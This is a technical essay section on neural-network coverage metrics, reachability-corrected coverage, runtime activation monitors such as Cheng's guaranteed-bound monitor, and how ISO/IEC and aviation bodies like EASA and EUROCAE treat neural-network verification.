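If the network only receives inputs between −1 and 1, the rise to 100% comes entirely from inputs it will never receive. Coverage is also 3/5 for both the full square and a tiny region at its centre. Yu proposed a way to compute the set's volume. Reporting that as well would show the difference in size, but not whether the set contains the inputs that matter.

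Covering a neuron is also not evidence that the network's output is correct. In ordinary testing, someone compares each test's result with the expected one. Nobody can do this individually for infinitely many inputs, so NC-some counts the neurons that tests from the set could activate, whether or not anyone has checked the outputs. Checking all the outputs at once requires a property that they should satisfy, and a developer who has one can verify it directly.

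### Removing uncoverable neurons from the denominator

One reply is that reachability analysis can correct the coverage of an ordinary test suite:

corrected coverage = (neurons that at least one test activates) / (neurons that some input in X can activate)

For the two original tests and the full square, this gives 3/3 instead of 3/5. If a tool leaves some neurons undecided, the result is a range. In the ACAS Xu experiment by Gokulanathan and colleagues, the random tests have a corrected coverage of 95.9% if all the undecided neurons are coverable and 99.9% if none are, compared with 92.1% before the correction. Adding the 15 activating inputs the solver found raises the range to 96.0%–100%.

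The correction gives testers a goal they can reach, which is better than an arbitrary target such as 80%. It also removes the incentive to enlarge the input set. If r rises from 1 to 1.7, n4 and n5 become coverable and the corrected coverage of the two tests falls from 3/3 to 3/5. But a developer can now raise the corrected coverage by shrinking the input set, so a coverage report still has to specify that set.

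Corrected coverage is no better at finding faults. The two tests score 100% and still miss the violation at (1, 1).

### Networks without a written specification

Coverage requires no statement about the correct output, so engineers can measure it for the many perception tasks where nobody can write the property that direct verification needs. They can express a rule for an aircraft in terms of distances and angles, but they have no formula that picks out all images containing a pedestrian, so they can't use a verifier to prove that the network recognises every pedestrian.

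This reply is only partly convincing. A verifier can check robustness around a labelled image using only the label and a limit on how far the pixels may change. Computing the coverage of a set of images requires a description of that set, which is hard to write for the same reason that the pedestrian property is. The ordinary coverage of a test suite requires neither the property nor the description, but it doesn't need reachability analysis either. Reachability analysis adds a list of neurons that no test can activate. If the input set is a box of pixel values, it includes images of static, so the list leaves out neurons that respond only to static.

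### Covering inputs as tests

When a solver proves that a neuron is coverable, it usually returns an input that activates the neuron. For n3, the linear program in the section on star sets returned (1, 1), the input that breaks the limit of 1.5, so the search for coverage found a failure that the original tests missed.

That is partly luck, because the program looks for the largest value of n3, and y happens to rise with n3. If the unsafe outputs were those between 0.4 and 0.6, the same input would pass. A developer who knows which outputs are unsafe would do better to have the solver search for inputs that produce them. In Issue 2 of its concept paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) similarly suggests using a mixed-integer solver as an adversary and adding the inputs it finds to the training data.

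Covering inputs are more useful when nobody has a property to verify but someone can judge individual outputs. The ACAS Xu networks approximate lookup tables, so a developer could check the network's advice on each of the solver's 15 inputs against the table. For an image classifier, a person would have to label each new image, and if the solver can choose any pixel values, the image may not be recognizable. Evidence from image classifiers also gives little reason to expect tests chosen for coverage to find more faults than other tests.

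### Monitors for unfamiliar activation patterns

The ranges of hidden neurons can also be useful after deployment. An activation monitor compares the neuron outputs for each new input with those recorded on the training data and warns if they differ too much. The system can then slow down or hand over control.

The monitor in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (2018) stores a "comfort zone" for each class. The zone contains the activation patterns of one layer on all correctly classified training images, plus any pattern that differs from one of these in at most γ neurons. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) describes a simpler monitor that records each neuron's lowest and highest output, adds a margin and warns when an output leaves this range. Without the margin, these are the ranges that neuron boundary coverage uses, so a test that raises boundary coverage in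 the monitored layer also triggers the monitor. Such tests are a natural way to check that the monitor works.

Cheng (2020), in *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns*, tried activation monitors on a laboratory race track and found that small changes, for instance in the lighting, could cause too many false alarms. The proposed solution uses guaranteed bounds:

1. Take a training input and consider all inputs that differ from it by at most Δ in each dimension. (The changes can also start at a layer inside the network.)
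2. Bound each monitored neuron's output over this region, using intervals, zonotopes or star sets.
3. Record the neuron as on if its lower bound is above the threshold, as off if its upper bound is at or below the threshold, and as "don't care" otherwise.
4. Accept every pattern that matches the record for at least one training input.

Step 3 gives the same three results as a coverage analysis (always covered, uncoverable and undecided), but for a small region around each training input. This guarantees that the monitor never warns about an input within Δ of a training input.

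Suppose a monitor checks n1 and n2, and the training inputs are (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5), both from the same class. The first turns on only n1 and the second only n2. The input (0.5, 0.45) is almost identical to the first training input, but it turns on both neurons, so a monitor that accepts only the stored patterns warns about it. Allowing one neuron to differ (γ = 1) prevents this false alarm, but the monitor then accepts all four possible patterns and so never warns about any input.

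With Δ = 0.1, the bounds around (0.5, 0.5) prove that n1 is always on but leave n2 undecided. Around (0.5, −0.5), they prove that n2 is always on and leave n1 undecided. The monitor therefore accepts (0.5, 0.45) and still warns when both neurons are off. However, it also accepts (1, −0.5), which turns on both neurons but is much further from the training data.

Cheng tested the method on a network that computed a path for a small vehicle from camera images. The best ordinary monitor gave false alarms on 0.62% of inputs, and adding guaranteed bounds reduced this to 0.125%. At 30 images per second, that would still mean a false alarm about every 27 seconds. The monitor with guaranteed bounds detected unfamiliar scenes, such as darkness, a construction site or ice on the track, at roughly the same rate as the ordinary one. Some other monitors gave no false alarms but rarely gave any warnings.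 Cheng calls this evaluation preliminary.

The implementation used intervals, the loosest of the three kinds of bound. Looser bounds never break the guarantee against false alarms, but they produce more "don't care" entries, so the monitor accepts more patterns. Star sets should therefore give a stricter monitor, but it would take more computation to build. Running it would take no longer, because it only involves looking up each new input's pattern.

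A network can give the right output for an unfamiliar input. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) points out that even the training data often contains misclassified inputs, and it evaluates monitors by whether they reject wrong predictions and accept right ones. Cheng's experiment instead measured whether the vehicle had left its intended conditions.

Monitoring is the most convincing of these replies, because it uses reachability to solve a problem that more testing would not. But the monitor requires a result for each neuron and does not use the coverage percentage.

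### Testing standards

*Guidelines on the testing of AI-based systems*, a 2020 technical report from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, lists six coverage measures for neural networks, including neuron coverage and sign-sign coverage, and discusses their effectiveness separately. The report is guidance, not a standard that developers must meet.

The Johner Institute, a consultancy, criticises it for giving each measure only a couple of sentences and for not explaining how valid the measures are for different inputs and architectures. The institute also objects to counting a neuron as activated whenever its output is above zero. A sigmoid neuron's output is always above zero, so by that rule a single test would cover every sigmoid neuron in a network.

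ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI*, a newer specification, bases the choice of testing techniques on the risks of the particular system.

### Aviation guidance

EASA's concept paper uses the word "coverage" for something else. To show that they have finished verifying a trained model, applicants should confirm that their checks cover

- all the requirements for the machine-learning component;
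- all pairs of operating parameters, when they evaluate performance;
- the whole operating domain, when they check that small changes to the input don't upset the model.

This list does not include neurons. Suppose the operating parameters are weather (clear, rain or fog), light (day, dusk or night) and runway surface (dry or wet). There are 21 pairs of values from different parameters, such as fog at night, and nine well-chosen tests can cover them all. Measuring coverage of these pairs can reveal that a test suite has no foggy nights, even if no neuron in the network responds to them. Unlike neuron coverage, however, it depends on engineers thinking of the right parameters.

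NASA takes a similar view in a 2024 document on assurance evidence, which refers to the coverage of requirements by the model's input space and the data.

Formal methods, which include reachability analysis, have a clearer role. EASA calls them "promising" for showing robustness in adverse conditions, but says that current methods appear to be limited to local evaluations. It expects that applicants will need specific verification methods, such as formal ones, to show that converting or optimising a trained model has not damaged its properties. EASA also asks applicants to assess how pruning affects a model's behaviour. A coverage analysis would provide direct evidence of this for every input in the analysed set if it proved that the deleted neurons were uncoverable.

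EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA*, a 2023 study with the manufacturer Collins Aerospace, used formal methods to check the stability, robustness and intended behaviour of a network that estimates the remaining life of mechanical bearings. It concluded that the tools needed further development to handle larger models.

The rules are unfinished. According to Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, public comments on EASA's first proposed AI regulations closed in March 2026, and a second proposal will apply them to individual areas of aviation. The industry standard for machine learning in aircraft, ED-324, is still a draft. *WG-114*, the web page of the EUROCAE working group writing it, lists a target publication date of 31 December 2026.

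Slides on SAE International and EUROCAE's draft *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) explain why existing software standards don't fit neural networks. Engineers can trace conventional source code back to functional requirements, but not the low-level design that training produces. An inactive neuron usually has no requirement attached to it. This weakens the analogy with code coverage, where an unexecuted statement can point to a missing test for a particular requirement.

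The draft covers only supervised models that stop learning before deployment, and only up to assurance level C on a scale where A is the most critical. Developers could not use it to certify a neural network for the most critical functions, where ordinary software must meet MC/DC.
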